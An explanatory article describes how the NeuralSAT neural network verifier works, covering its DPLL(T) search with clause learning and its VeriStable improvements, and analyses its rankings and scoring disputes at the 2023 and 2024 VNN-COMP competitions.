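# NeuralSAT in the 2023 and 2024 neural network verification competitions (VNN-COMP)

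## What is NeuralSAT, and how does it verify a neural network?

NeuralSAT is a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute stated properties of neural networks. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built it, and Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia co-wrote the papers that describe it. Developers of verifiers have met every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. NeuralSAT first competed in 2023 and came fourth, according to *NeuralSAT*, a later paper by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer.

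A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The most common activation function in this field is ReLU, defined as max(x, 0). A ReLU neuron with a positive input is active and passes the input on unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The network learns its weights in training, and people can rarely predict from them how it will behave on a new input. Testing helps, but it covers only the inputs someone tries.

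A verifier tries to prove a statement about all of the infinitely many inputs in some region. One standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. A typical ACAS Xu property requires a certain output to stay below a threshold when another aircraft is far away and much slower. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given picture alters the label.

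### The verification problem

Properties like these have two parts, an input condition and an output condition. Whenever the input meets the first, the output must meet the second. Verifiers turn the question round and look for a violation. Given a network N, they ask whether three things can hold at once:

N ∧ (input condition) ∧ ¬(output condition)

Here N stands for the equations that relate the network's outputs to its inputs, and ¬ means "not". If some input makes all three true, the answer is *sat* (satisfiable), and that input is a counterexample. If no input does, the answer is *unsat* and the property holds.

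Anyone can easily check a sat answer by running the network on the counterexample. Checking an unsat answer is harder because a full record of the proof may take a great deal of memory even for a small network, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Users therefore rely heavily on the verifier being *sound*, which means that it never reports that a property holds when it does not. A *complete* verifier would decide every problem in its supported class if it had unlimited time, but even a sound and complete verifier may not answer before the time limit.

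In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) adapt an older proof about logic solvers to show that NeuralSAT's algorithm is sound, complete and guaranteed to terminate. The proof covers the algorithm's abstract rules, and running code can still fail to follow them exactly. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) note in *PICID* that many verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, whose numerical errors may compromise soundness.

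The ReLUs make the problem hard. If it were known whether each neuron was active, the network would reduce to a linear function, and linear programming (a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints) could solve the problem quickly. But each undecided ReLU can be active or inactive, so n of them allow up to 2^n combinations, called activation patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which allows up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns. In practice, many neurons can be decided early. For example, a neuron whose input must lie between 0.5 and 2.5 is always active, so only one case needs checking.

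### A small example

Take a made-up network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), y = h1 + h2

The property is y ≤ 1.2. It is true because y is the absolute value of x, but a verifier has to establish this from the equations. The verifier searches for an x with y > 1.2.

Simple interval bounds put h1 and h2 each between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 2, which doesn't rule out y reaching 1.2. The bound is loose because h1 and h2 are bounded separately, although they can't both be positive. So the verifier splits on h1. If h1 is active, x is positive, so h2 is 0 and y ≤ 1. If h1 is inactive, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. Since y can't reach 1.2 in either case, the answer is unsat.

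Tighter bounds would have made the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line joining its two end points, so h1 ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. NeuralSAT uses linear bounds of this kind, so it would not need to search on such a small network. On large networks, even these bounds are looser than the network's true output range, so NeuralSAT has to search.

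### The search, step by step

NeuralSAT organizes its case-splitting with DPLL(T), the scheme behind modern logic solvers such as Z3. DPLL is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed the original method in the early 1960s. The T stands for theory, meaning the subject that the Boolean variables describe. NeuralSAT gives each ReLU one Boolean variable, which is true when the ReLU is active and false when it is inactive, and the theory is the arithmetic of the network.

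The search begins with no neuron assigned and then repeats a loop, which the DPLL(T) paper describes in full. Each pass starts with a decision, in which NeuralSAT picks an undecided neuron and guesses a value for it. It chooses the neuron by estimating how much splitting on each candidate would tighten the output bounds.

The next step is Boolean constraint propagation. The program stores a set of clauses. Each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must be true, such as "neuron 1 is active or neuron 3 is active". If all but one are false, the remaining one must be true. That new value may force others, so the program repeats the step until no more values are forced.

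The decided ReLUs are now linear, so NeuralSAT uses a linear program to check whether any input satisfies them along with the rest of the problem. If one does and every neuron has been assigned, NeuralSAT has found a violation and returns sat. If some neurons are still unassigned, it propagates bounds through the network layer by layer. It drops the branch if the output bounds rule out a violation. Otherwise, the same calculation often shows that some unassigned neurons can only fall on one side of zero, and NeuralSAT assigns those without guessing. Duong and colleagues put the average overhead of this last step at about 4%.

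A dead branch counts as a conflict. Conflict analysis traces which assignments led to it and produces a clause forbidding that combination. The program stores this learned clause and backtracks, erasing the guesses that the conflict ruled out and everything that followed from them. If a conflict arises when no guess is left to undo, no pattern can work and the answer is unsat.

If NeuralSAT used only interval bounds, it would process the small network above as follows. It guesses that h1 is inactive and finds y ≤ 1, which is a conflict. It then learns the one-item clause "h1 is active" and backtracks to the start. Propagation makes h1 active, and the bounds again give y ≤ 1. This time there is no guess to undo, so NeuralSAT returns unsat.

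On harder problems, a poor early choice of which neurons to split can trap the search in an unproductive region. NeuralSAT therefore restarts occasionally, dropping all its assignments but keeping the learned clauses, and then splits the neurons in a different order.

Before searching, NeuralSAT runs adversarial attacks, which try to find a counterexample quickly by sampling or following gradients. For networks with only a few inputs, it splits the input region instead of neurons.

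### What a learned clause is worth

Suppose the search tries neuron 5 active and neurons 1 and 3 inactive, and the bounds then exclude a violation. If neurons 1 and 3 being inactive is enough to cause this conflict, the learned clause is "neuron 1 is active or neuron 3 is active". When the search later tries neuron 5 inactive and then neuron 3 inactive, propagation immediately makes neuron 1 active. The clause prevents neurons 1 and 3 from both being inactive again, whatever values the other neurons take, so the program doesn't need to compute bounds for that combination.

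A conflict can also arise from a chain of forced values. In an example from the DPLL(T) paper, the program guesses that neuron 5 is inactive at its third decision and that neuron 1 is active at its sixth. Stored clauses then force neurons 2, 3 and 4 to be active, but another clause forbids 3 and 4 from both being active. The program traces the chain back and derives the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". The fourth and fifth decisions did not contribute to the conflict, so the search returns directly to the third.

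All this depends on the clause being short. A clause that names every guess on the path rules out only that path, which the search has just left and would not revisit. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) give an example with two neurons in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. If a search splits on neuron 1, then on neuron 3, and refutes the case where both are inactive, every remaining branch already has at least one of them active, so the new constraint adds nothing. The constraint helps only if the program can shorten it or the search builds a different tree. Restarting makes the search build a different tree, which is a good reason to treat clause learning and restarting as one technique.

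In an early test of NeuralSAT, Duong and colleagues generated 42 image-classification networks of varied architecture and discarded the problems that two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. This left 60 hard problems. With a limit of 1,800 seconds per problem, NeuralSAT proved 58 properties with up to three restarts and 38 without restarts, a gain of 53%. The median number of decisions was 9% lower with restarts. Within the same time limit, α,β-CROWN proved all 60.

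However, both versions in the experiment learn clauses and differ only in their restarts, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes merely from a second attempt with another splitting order. A third version that restarts but discards its clauses would have shown this. The paper argues that restarting without the clauses would bring limited benefit, but does not test it. The paper also emphasizes how many patterns a clause can block. In a network of 62,464 neurons, a learned clause of average length 16 can block 2^62,448 patterns, which is one in 65,536 of all patterns.

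*DeepCDCL* (2024) provides some outside support. It presents another verifier with clause learning, which was faster than the older tool Marabou in most cases on ACAS Xu and on handwritten digits, especially where the answer was unsat. This comparison is also between whole programs, so it does not isolate the effect of the learned clauses.

### How the other main tools work

The leading verifiers all compute bounds and split cases, but they differ in how they compute the bounds and in what information they keep from a failed branch.

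α,β-CROWN, which won the competition every year from 2021 to 2024, uses branch and bound. It splits ReLUs much as NeuralSAT does and bounds large batches of cases on a graphics processor, but in its plain form (the β-CROWN algorithm) nothing passes from a refuted branch to the others. Its 2024 version is no longer so plain. Zhou and colleagues added a method, BICCOS, that turns refuted branches into linear constraints, or cuts. For neurons 1 and 3 above, the cut is z1 + z3 ≥ 1, where each z runs from 0 (inactive) to 1 (active). A clause has to wait until all but one of its neurons have values, whereas a cut can tighten the bounds before the search has split either neuron. On the 2024 benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues report 125 proofs with these cuts and 119 with β-CROWN.

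Marabou is the verifier most similar to NeuralSAT. It treats the whole query as a constraint problem, uses an optimizer for the linear part and splits the ReLUs case by case. It did not have full clause learning when NeuralSAT appeared. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes that as an ongoing effort, and Isac and colleagues later added it by combining Marabou with a modern logic solver.

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses abstract interpretation. It encloses all the permitted inputs in a simple geometric shape, then computes how each layer of the network changes the shape, so that it always contains every reachable value. If the final shape contains no violation, the property holds. Otherwise, PyRAT splits the inputs or, on larger networks, the ReLUs, and tries again. Its developers say this makes it complete for ReLU networks (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International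 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

### What changed for 2024

NeuralSAT gained neuron stabilization, parallel search and new restart strategies for its second competition, where it ranked eighth in the original table and second in the corrected one. It also gained support for more kinds of layers and activation functions. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the three changes to the search under the name VeriStable.

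A neuron is stable if it stays on one side of zero for all the inputs under consideration. Earlier researchers had encouraged stability through training, or had replaced some ReLUs with linear functions, which meant that they verified a modified network. VeriStable keeps the network unchanged and relies on the fact that a neuron may become stable once the search has fixed some others. It writes the current state of the search as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. It then ranks the undecided neurons, putting those with a bound close to zero first, and uses an external solver to tighten the bounds of the first k. In the paper's small example, this shrinks one neuron's range from [−0.16, 0.9] to [0, 0.9], so the neuron is active and the number of possible patterns falls from 16 to 8. If the solver doesn't finish, the search continues with the bounds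 it had.

VeriStable searches both values of each split in parallel instead of guessing one. It keeps the two values as separate branches, processes up to n branches together, and pools the clauses learned from them before the next round. It does not need to backtrack because the other value is already in the queue. The restart rule now depends on how many branches are done and how many are still waiting.

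Duong and colleagues measured each addition on 51 hard problems involving handwritten digits, with 900 seconds for each.

| Version | Problems solved (of 51) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| Stabilization only | 6 | 833 |
| Parallel search only | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel search and stabilization | 38 | 431 |
| All three | 48 | 330 |

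Stabilization helps the earlier version solve only 2 more problems, but it helps the parallel version solve 24 more. The paper plausibly explains that stabilization narrows the search tree, so a batch of fixed size covers more of it.

The twelvefold improvement from 4 to 48 needs careful interpretation because the team had removed every problem that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve in 200 seconds, which favors a newcomer over those two. α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the 51 problems, using settings borrowed from a similar benchmark. The paper's counts for the study's other benchmarks, all from the 2022 competition, total 392 proved properties each for VeriStable and α,β-CROWN.

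## How did NeuralSAT come fourth in 2023?

NeuralSAT entered VNN-COMP 2023 without the three changes that VeriStable later made to its search. It came fourth of the seven teams that competed that July, with 547.0 points out of a possible 1,000, according to the organizers' report, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). α,β-CROWN won by a wide margin. Marabou came second and PyRAT third, both less than 50 points ahead of NeuralSAT, so the order of these three depends on details of the scoring.

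### The rules

The organizers ran all the tools through an automatic pipeline on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Each team had to choose its tool's settings before the final test problems became public, so it could tune the tool to a type of network but not to individual problems.

A benchmark counted toward the ranking if at least two competing teams nominated it. Ten benchmarks qualified, and the organizers ran four more without scoring them. Each instance had its own time limit, and the limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours. The traffic sign benchmark reached that maximum, with 45 instances of 480 seconds each. Postovan and Erașcu, who designed it, describe the benchmark and the scoring in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023).

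A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer, whether it proved the property or refuted it, with no bonus for speed. It lost 150 points for each wrong answer, so one mistake cancelled 15 correct answers. A tool that answered sat without supplying a valid counterexample received the same penalty.

The organizers then compared each tool's points with those of the best tool on the same benchmark:

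benchmark score = 100 × (tool's points) ÷ (best tool's points)

A negative total counted as 0, and the ten benchmark scores added up to the final result.

This formula gives every benchmark equal weight, however many instances it has, so a wrong answer lowers a tool's score more on a small benchmark. ACAS Xu had 186 instances and TLL Verify Bench had 32, going by the 2024 versions that Duong and colleagues later reran. If one tool solves every instance and a second gets just one wrong, the second has 1,700 points against 1,860 on ACAS Xu and scores 91.4. On TLL Verify Bench it has 160 against 320 and scores 50.

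### What the tools had to verify

Three of the ten benchmarks used fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. The ACAS Xu networks, which produce aircraft advisories, have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (learned numbers). The networks in TLL Verify Bench have two inputs but up to 67 million parameters. Dist Shift tests whether a classifier of handwritten digits still works when the style of the digits changes.

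Another three used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole input and are the standard design for images. The networks in Collins RUL CNN use sensor readings to estimate how long a piece of equipment will last. VGGNet16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, by far the largest network in the competition.

The third was traffic sign recognition. Its networks sort pictures into 43 classes of German road sign. They are *binarized*, meaning their weights and activations are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, and such networks fit on the small computers in cars. They use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to +1 as its input passes zero, instead of the usual ReLU.

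For each traffic sign instance, a verifier must determine whether a network still labels a picture correctly when every pixel value may change by up to a fixed amount, which is 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. If a pixel has the value 24 and the permitted change is 10, it can range from 14 to 34. A picture of 30 by 30 pixels in three colors has 2,700 such ranges. In one example, the correct class is number 38, and the verifier searches for a permitted picture on which any of the other 42 classes scores at least as high. Postovan and Erașcu made 45 instances from three networks, three pictures for each network and the five permitted changes. They explained in a talk that September that the scored version used different pictures from the public one so that nobody could tune a solver to them.

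The other four benchmarks had more complex structures. The cGAN benchmark joins a network that generates images to one that evaluates them. The nn4sys networks perform tasks in computer systems such as databases, and a property can split into as many as 11,000 separate regions. The ml4acopf networks predict how to run an electricity grid.

The last benchmark, ViT, contains vision transformers, which treat a picture as a sequence of patches. The instances are local robustness problems on 32-by-32-pixel color pictures. These networks have at most 76,000 parameters, far fewer than VGGNet16, but they contain softmax layers, which use exponentials and division. Splitting ReLUs does not make these layers linear, so a verifier also needs good bounds for softmax.

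### The results

| Rank | Tool | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 930.9 |
| 2 | Marabou | 594.1 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 585.5 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 547.0 |
| 5 | nnenum | 441.9 |
| 6 | NNV | 176.4 |
| 7 | FastBATLLNN | 100.0 |

NeuralSAT finished 38.5 points behind PyRAT and 47.1 behind Marabou. Both gaps were less than half of what a single benchmark was worth. It finished 105.1 points ahead of nnenum.

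NeuralSAT earned its points on seven of the ten benchmarks. Postovan and Erașcu took the sizes below from a draft of the organizers' report.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | NeuralSAT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 100 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 98.9 |
| Dist Shift | 792 | 342,000–855,000 | 98.6 |
| cGAN | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 66.7 |
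| nn4sys | 1–308 | 33,000–37 million | 42.8 |
| VGGNet16 | 150,000 | 138 million | 40.0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 2,700–12,000 | 905,000–1.7 million | 0 |
| ml4acopf | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | no score |
| ViT | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | no score |

NeuralSAT earned 397.5 of its 547.0 points (73%) on the first four benchmarks, where it matched the best tool or came within 1.4 points of it. These benchmarks are more conventional than the others, with fully connected or plain convolutional networks and fewer than 1,000 inputs. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, since NeuralSAT scored 100 on networks with up to 67 million parameters and 0 on vision transformers a thousandth of that size.

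NeuralSAT lost most of its points because of its limited coverage. It earned no points on three benchmarks and less than half of the best tool's points on two more. Its developers then added support for more kinds of layers and activation functions, which fits this explanation.

The strong scores are weaker evidence for clause learning than they seem. If the 2023 version of NeuralSAT already split the input region on networks with few inputs, it made little use of clauses about neurons on ACAS Xu and TLL Verify Bench. Its results on those benchmarks may be due more to fast bounds and input splitting than to the DPLL(T) search.

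NeuralSAT and two other tools scored 100% in the TLL category, though Duong and colleagues say that NeuralSAT won it. One of the other two was FastBATLLNN, a specialized verifier for this type of network, and all its points came from this category.

NeuralSAT also received the New Participant Award and did well on 2022 benchmarks that did not count toward the ranking. These benchmarks are a weaker test than new problems because they had been public since the previous competition, so any team could have tested its tool on them in advance.

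### The 35 penalties

The organizers recorded 35 penalties against NeuralSAT. In the detailed results, all 35 are under the traffic sign recognition benchmark, but a footnote in the same report attributes them to misread constraints in the nn4sys benchmark.

The 35 penalties can't have come from nn4sys, because NeuralSAT scored 42.8 on that benchmark and would have scored 0 with them. Together they subtract 5,250 points, so a tool would need at least 526 correct answers on the same benchmark to finish above zero. The 2024 version of nn4sys had only 194 instances.

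An earlier count makes the matter stranger. Postovan and Erașcu published these results for traffic signs, which they had received from the organizers:

| Tool | Properties refuted | Penalties | Points | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 18 | 1 | 30 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 3 | −60 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 1 | −80 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 31 | 4 | −290 | 0 |

No tool proved any property. Marabou scored the full 100 because it was the only tool with a positive total, although α,β-CROWN had more than twice as many correct answers.

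NeuralSAT's 31 accepted answers and 4 penalties add up to 35, the number of penalties in the final report. The organizers therefore seem to have rescored the benchmark and rejected every answer NeuralSAT gave. α,β-CROWN's total of 930.9 also supports a rescoring. Each of the ten benchmarks is worth at most 100, so a tool that scores 0 on one of them can't get more than 900. α,β-CROWN must therefore have received at least 30.9 for traffic signs in the final version.

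If the 35 answers are the same ones, at least 31 of them were claimed counterexamples, and the other four could be either claimed counterexamples or claimed proofs. That makes the penalties less worrying than 35 false proofs would be, because users can easily check a counterexample but not a proof.

The cause is unclear from the published accounts. In their September talk, Postovan and Erașcu still listed the wrong outputs as something to investigate. The footnote may explain the error correctly but name the wrong benchmark, since a program that misreads the list of 42 rival classes could return pictures that don't violate the property being checked. But then it is hard to see why the first check accepted 31 of them.

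Rounding errors are another possibility. A tiny numerical difference between NeuralSAT's calculation and the organizers' could flip a neuron from −1 to +1 and change the label, because the sign function jumps at zero. A stricter second check might then reject results that the first had accepted. This is speculation, and it doesn't explain why α,β-CROWN benefited from the rescoring.

The rescoring didn't change NeuralSAT's total, because −290 and −5,250 both count as 0. Without the penalties, though, NeuralSAT might have placed higher. If the other tools' scores had stayed the same, it would have passed PyRAT with more than 38.5 points on this benchmark, and Marabou too with more than 47.1.

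### How firm is fourth place?

The organizers also published an alternative ranking, which penalizes tools for omitting the network's output from a counterexample file or getting it wrong. Such a file should contain the input that breaks the property and the network's output for that input. NeuralSAT is third in this ranking, and PyRAT drops to fifth.

Both methods are reasonable. A counterexample with a missing output can still be valid, because the organizers can compute the output themselves. A wrong output is more serious, because it suggests that the tool evaluates the network differently from the standard calculation. The alternative scoring treats both faults alike, so PyRAT's fall does not by itself show that its answers were unreliable.

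Marabou's second place is a more serious problem with the ranking, because Marabou scored 100 on the vision transformer benchmark with results that turned out to be unsound. The organizers acknowledge this in notes to their report, but the overall table still includes the 100 points. Without them, Marabou would have 494.1 points (a figure the organizers did not publish) and would rank below NeuralSAT.

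Removing Marabou's results would also change the other tools' scores on that benchmark, because they would be measured against a different best tool. PyRAT could only gain, so it would stay ahead of NeuralSAT. nnenum could gain at most 100 points, reaching 541.9, which is still below 547.0. NeuralSAT would therefore be third under the main scoring rules. Combining this correction with the stricter treatment of counterexample files might put NeuralSAT second, depending on how many points Marabou keeps under those rules.

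The organizers do not appear to have revised the 2023 table. The public listing for their report shows only one version, dated December 28, 2023. In a paper written after the 2024 competition, Duong and colleagues still list NeuralSAT as fourth in 2023.

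## Why is NeuralSAT ranked both eighth and second in 2024?

The VNN-COMP 2024 report contains two rankings. In the original table, NeuralSAT is last of eight tools with 0 points, because the scoring script could not read the format of its counterexamples and treated each one as a wrong answer. In the corrected table, it is second to α,β-CROWN with 1,113.1 points. Fixing the format problem accounts for only about 725 of those points. The rest must come from benchmarks for which the original tables show no NeuralSAT results, and the organizers do not explain where the new results came from.

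### What changed in 2024

Six of the seven tools from 2023 returned, all except FastBATLLNN. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and NeVer2, from the universities of Genoa, Sassari and Kent, joined them.

The 2024 competition was the first with two scored tracks. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the teams voted for it, and the extended track if it received at least one vote. This produced 12 regular benchmarks and 8 extended ones. The organizers scored two versions of ml4acopf, the electricity grid benchmark, so the extended track was worth up to 900 points.

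The vote was good for NeuralSAT. Six of the ten benchmarks from 2023 stayed in the regular track, while VGGNet16, traffic signs, ml4acopf and the vision transformers moved to the extended track. NeuralSAT had earned only 40.0 of its 547.0 points on those four in 2023.

Six benchmarks were new to the main ranking. Two of them, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, test image classifiers with 100 and 200 classes respectively. The networks have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters and are *residual*, meaning that shortcuts carry a layer's input past the layers that follow. Each benchmark has 200 instances, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and removed the images that a basic bound calculation could verify. In CIFAR-100, it kept some instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch verifiers that report false proofs.

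The safeNLP benchmark added language problems to the competition. Its two small networks classify sentences, one for a chatbot that must disclose that it is not human and the other for medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated variants of a sentence with the same meaning and took the smallest box that contains all the variants' lists. The verifier has to show that the network gives every point in the box the correct class. The benchmark has 1,080 of these problems, with a time limit of 20 seconds each.

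LinearizeNN concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The verifier checks whether the controller's output stays within a margin of the output of a much simpler linear model. The CORA team contributed a benchmark, also called CORA, which has a short time limit and uses image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons. The sixth addition, Metaroom, has convolutional networks with up to 7.4 million parameters.

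The scoring formula was the same as in 2023, so the 1,080 problems in safeNLP were worth as much as the 21 in cGAN.

### The two rankings

Brix and colleagues give these totals for the regular track:

| Tool | Original rank | Original score | Corrected rank | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,200.0 | 1 | 1,200.0 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 1,000.8 | 3 | 1,000.8 |
| Marabou | 3 | 751.0 | 4 | 751.0 |
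| nnenum | 4 | 572.5 | 5 | 572.5 |
| NNV | 5 | 530.0 | 6 | 530.0 |
| NeVer2 | 6 | 262.3 | 8 | 262.3 |
| CORA | 7 | 251.7 | 7 | 439.5 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1,113.1 |

Only NeuralSAT's and CORA's scores differ between the two rankings. α,β-CROWN kept its full 1,200 points after the correction, so NeuralSAT did not beat it on any benchmark.

NeuralSAT is fourth in the extended track in both tables, with 46.4 points in the original and 70.9 in the corrected one. α,β-CROWN has 900.0, PyRAT 398.5 and nnenum 72.2, and the other four tools have no score. nnenum earned all its points on VGGNet16. With one more traffic sign counterexample, NeuralSAT would have overtaken nnenum.

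### How correct answers became penalties

NeuralSAT's counterexample files departed from the prescribed text format in a way that Brix and colleagues call minor but do not describe. The script found no valid counterexample for any of the 281 sat answers it recorded from NeuralSAT in the regular track, so it applied the usual 150-point penalty to each. Unsat answers need no counterexample file, so NeuralSAT kept its credit for 489 proofs, more than NNV or NeVer2 had.

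On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT earned 1,380 points for proving 138 properties but lost 6,900 for its 46 sat answers. Its total was −5,520, which counted as 0. If each sat answer had earned 10 points, NeuralSAT would have had 1,840 points to the winner's 1,860, and a benchmark score of 98.9.

The same thing happened on every regular benchmark for which the original tables list NeuralSAT. The fifth column below shows what NeuralSAT would have scored if the script had accepted its sat answers. The organizers did not publish these figures, but they follow from the published counts. PyRAT's scores are included for comparison. The totals use unrounded scores.

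| Benchmark | Proofs | Penalties | Points | Score with sat answers accepted | PyRAT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 138 | 46 | −5,520 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| cGAN | 8 | 11 | −1,570 | 90.5 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89 | 23 | −2,560 | 75.2 | 61.7 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 30 | 32 | −4,500 | 100 | 93.5 |
| CORA | 23 | 134 | −19,870 | 99.4 | 94.9 |
| Metaroom | 91 | 7 | −140 | 100 | 99.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 95 | 11 | −700 | 60.9 | 45.4 |
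| TLL Verify Bench | 15 | 17 | −2,400 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 489 | 281 | | 724.9 | 693.5 |

On the Metaroom benchmark, NeuralSAT solved 98 of the 100 problems, as many as α,β-CROWN, but seven unreadable files were enough to reduce its score to zero.

Marabou received even more penalties, 403, but still came third. All but one were on safeNLP, so Marabou lost only that benchmark to penalties, while NeuralSAT's penalties were spread over eight benchmarks.

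There is good evidence that NeuralSAT's sat answers were right. Of the 281 penalties, 246 were on ACAS Xu, cGAN, CIFAR-100, Collins RUL CNN and CORA. In the organizers' list of individual results, all the penalized answers on these five benchmarks concern properties that α,β-CROWN refuted with an accepted counterexample. This confirms NeuralSAT's verdicts on those properties, but not that the inputs it supplied were valid counterexamples.

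This failure differs from the one in 2023. According to NeuralSAT's project page, the tool placed fourth that year because implementation bugs produced unsound results. Its developers say they have fixed the bugs.

The script penalized 101 of CORA's answers, and the organizers attribute this to the same kind of format problem. But at least two of the 101 were claimed counterexamples to properties that four or more other tools had proved, so the format cannot have been the only fault.

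### The organizers' account

Brix and colleagues accept part of the blame. They note that the competition rules described the expected format, but explain that the system showed teams whether each answer was sat or unsat when they submitted their tools. Those answers looked correct, so neither team noticed the problem. The organizers ran the scoring script only later, when they prepared the final results.

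They plan three remedies:

1. They will publish a more detailed specification of how tools should report sat answers and counterexamples.
2. They will run the full scoring code when a team submits its tool, so that the team can see any problem while there is still time to fix it.
3. They will change the script so that a file it cannot read counts as an error, worth 0 points, and no longer as a wrong answer.

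The third remedy would have only partly restored NeuralSAT's rank. With 0 points for each of the 281 answers, NeuralSAT would have scored 429.3 for its proofs alone and come sixth. The organizers say this remedy has advantages and drawbacks and that they will consult the participants. One likely drawback is that a tool could claim a violation and supply an unreadable file without risking a penalty. The second remedy is more useful because it prevents the error and still discourages false claims.

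Developers of both affected tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, helped run the next competition. VNN-COMP's 2025 website lists Hai Duong as one of the chairs responsible for the report and ThanhVu Nguyen as chair of the committee for papers about the tools. Tobias Ladner and Lukas Koller of the CORA team are responsible for the front end of the evaluation system.

### Where do the other 388 points come from?

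If the organizers had only accepted the 281 answers, NeuralSAT would have finished fourth with 724.9 points, just behind Marabou. The corrected score is 388.2 points higher.

NeuralSAT's total of 1,113.1 must include results from more than eight benchmarks, because eight are worth at most 800 points. The original tables have no NeuralSAT entries for Dist Shift, LinearizeNN, nn4sys and safeNLP. NeuralSAT would need at least 313.1 points from these four even with perfect scores on the first eight, and 388.2 out of a possible 400 if its results on the eight did not change. For example, 88.2 on safeNLP and full marks on the other three would give exactly the published total.

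The format problem does not explain why the four were missing. Every nn4sys property that any tool settled was proved to hold, so a fault in NeuralSAT's counterexample files could not have lost it any points there. Lack of support is also an unlikely reason, since NeuralSAT earned points on both nn4sys and Dist Shift in 2023. A failed installation or a crash could explain the missing results, but this is a guess.

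To add the missing results to the corrected table, the organizers may have recovered output from the original runs that their script had failed to process, or they may have run NeuralSAT again. The appendix with the corrected scores is titled "Results After Tool Updates", which suggests a new run with changed software, but the only explanation in its text is that the results came "after fixing these issues".

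By contrast, nothing in the extended track requires a new run to explain it. NeuralSAT originally scored 33.3 on VGGNet16 and 13.1 on the vision transformers, and received 11 penalties on traffic signs. Accepting those 11 answers adds 24.4 points and gives the corrected score of 70.9. CORA's corrected score doesn't require a new run either, because accepting all its penalized answers would have given it as much as 445.9.

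The organizers probably made the correction in the autumn of 2024, after a team had complained. They had presented the original results on July 23. In a message to the participants titled *VNN-COMP'24 Report*, Johnson (2024) wrote on October 11 that the organizers were "currently auditing some results based on feedback from participants". The report itself was almost final by December 19 and came out on December 28 with both rankings.

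The public account does not show what they reran, if anything, or which version of NeuralSAT they used. The report's description of NeuralSAT mentions the improvements made for 2024 but links to the 2023 version of the software. The accompanying list of benchmarks is also out of date. It includes one that was not in the 2024 competition and omits CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and CORA, on which NeuralSAT clearly ran. The appendix does not break down the corrected totals by benchmark. Its list of individual results still shows the original penalties, and it refers readers to scripts in an online repository for the corrected results.

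The report's chapter on the rules may also mislead readers, because it describes the appendix as an alternative ranking with *stricter* treatment of counterexample files. This description is probably left over from the 2023 report, which did contain such a ranking.

A new run could have given NeuralSAT an unfair advantage. By the autumn the final problems had been public for months, so its developers could have tuned the tool to them, which the deadline for settings had prevented in July. There is no evidence that they did so, and they say that the tool needs no tuning. The scores of the other six tools did not change, which suggests that those tools were not run again.

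Favoritism by the organizers seems unlikely. Three of the four organizers compete with their own tools (Haoze Wu with Marabou, Stanley Bak with nnenum and Taylor Johnson with NNV), and the correction moved all three down a place.

### Does second place hold up?

The comparison with PyRAT does not depend on the unexplained results. On the eight benchmarks with original data for both tools, NeuralSAT would score 724.9 points if its sat answers were accepted, compared with 693.5 for PyRAT and 541.5 for Marabou. NeuralSAT's lead over PyRAT comes mainly from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the two benchmarks with large residual networks.

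The 31-point lead on these eight benchmarks is modest, and it grows to 112 points in the corrected table. Much of the increase probably comes from nn4sys, where PyRAT scored only 27.3. Duong and colleagues later got results on all twelve benchmarks when they ran the 2024 version themselves, so a high score on the missing four is plausible.

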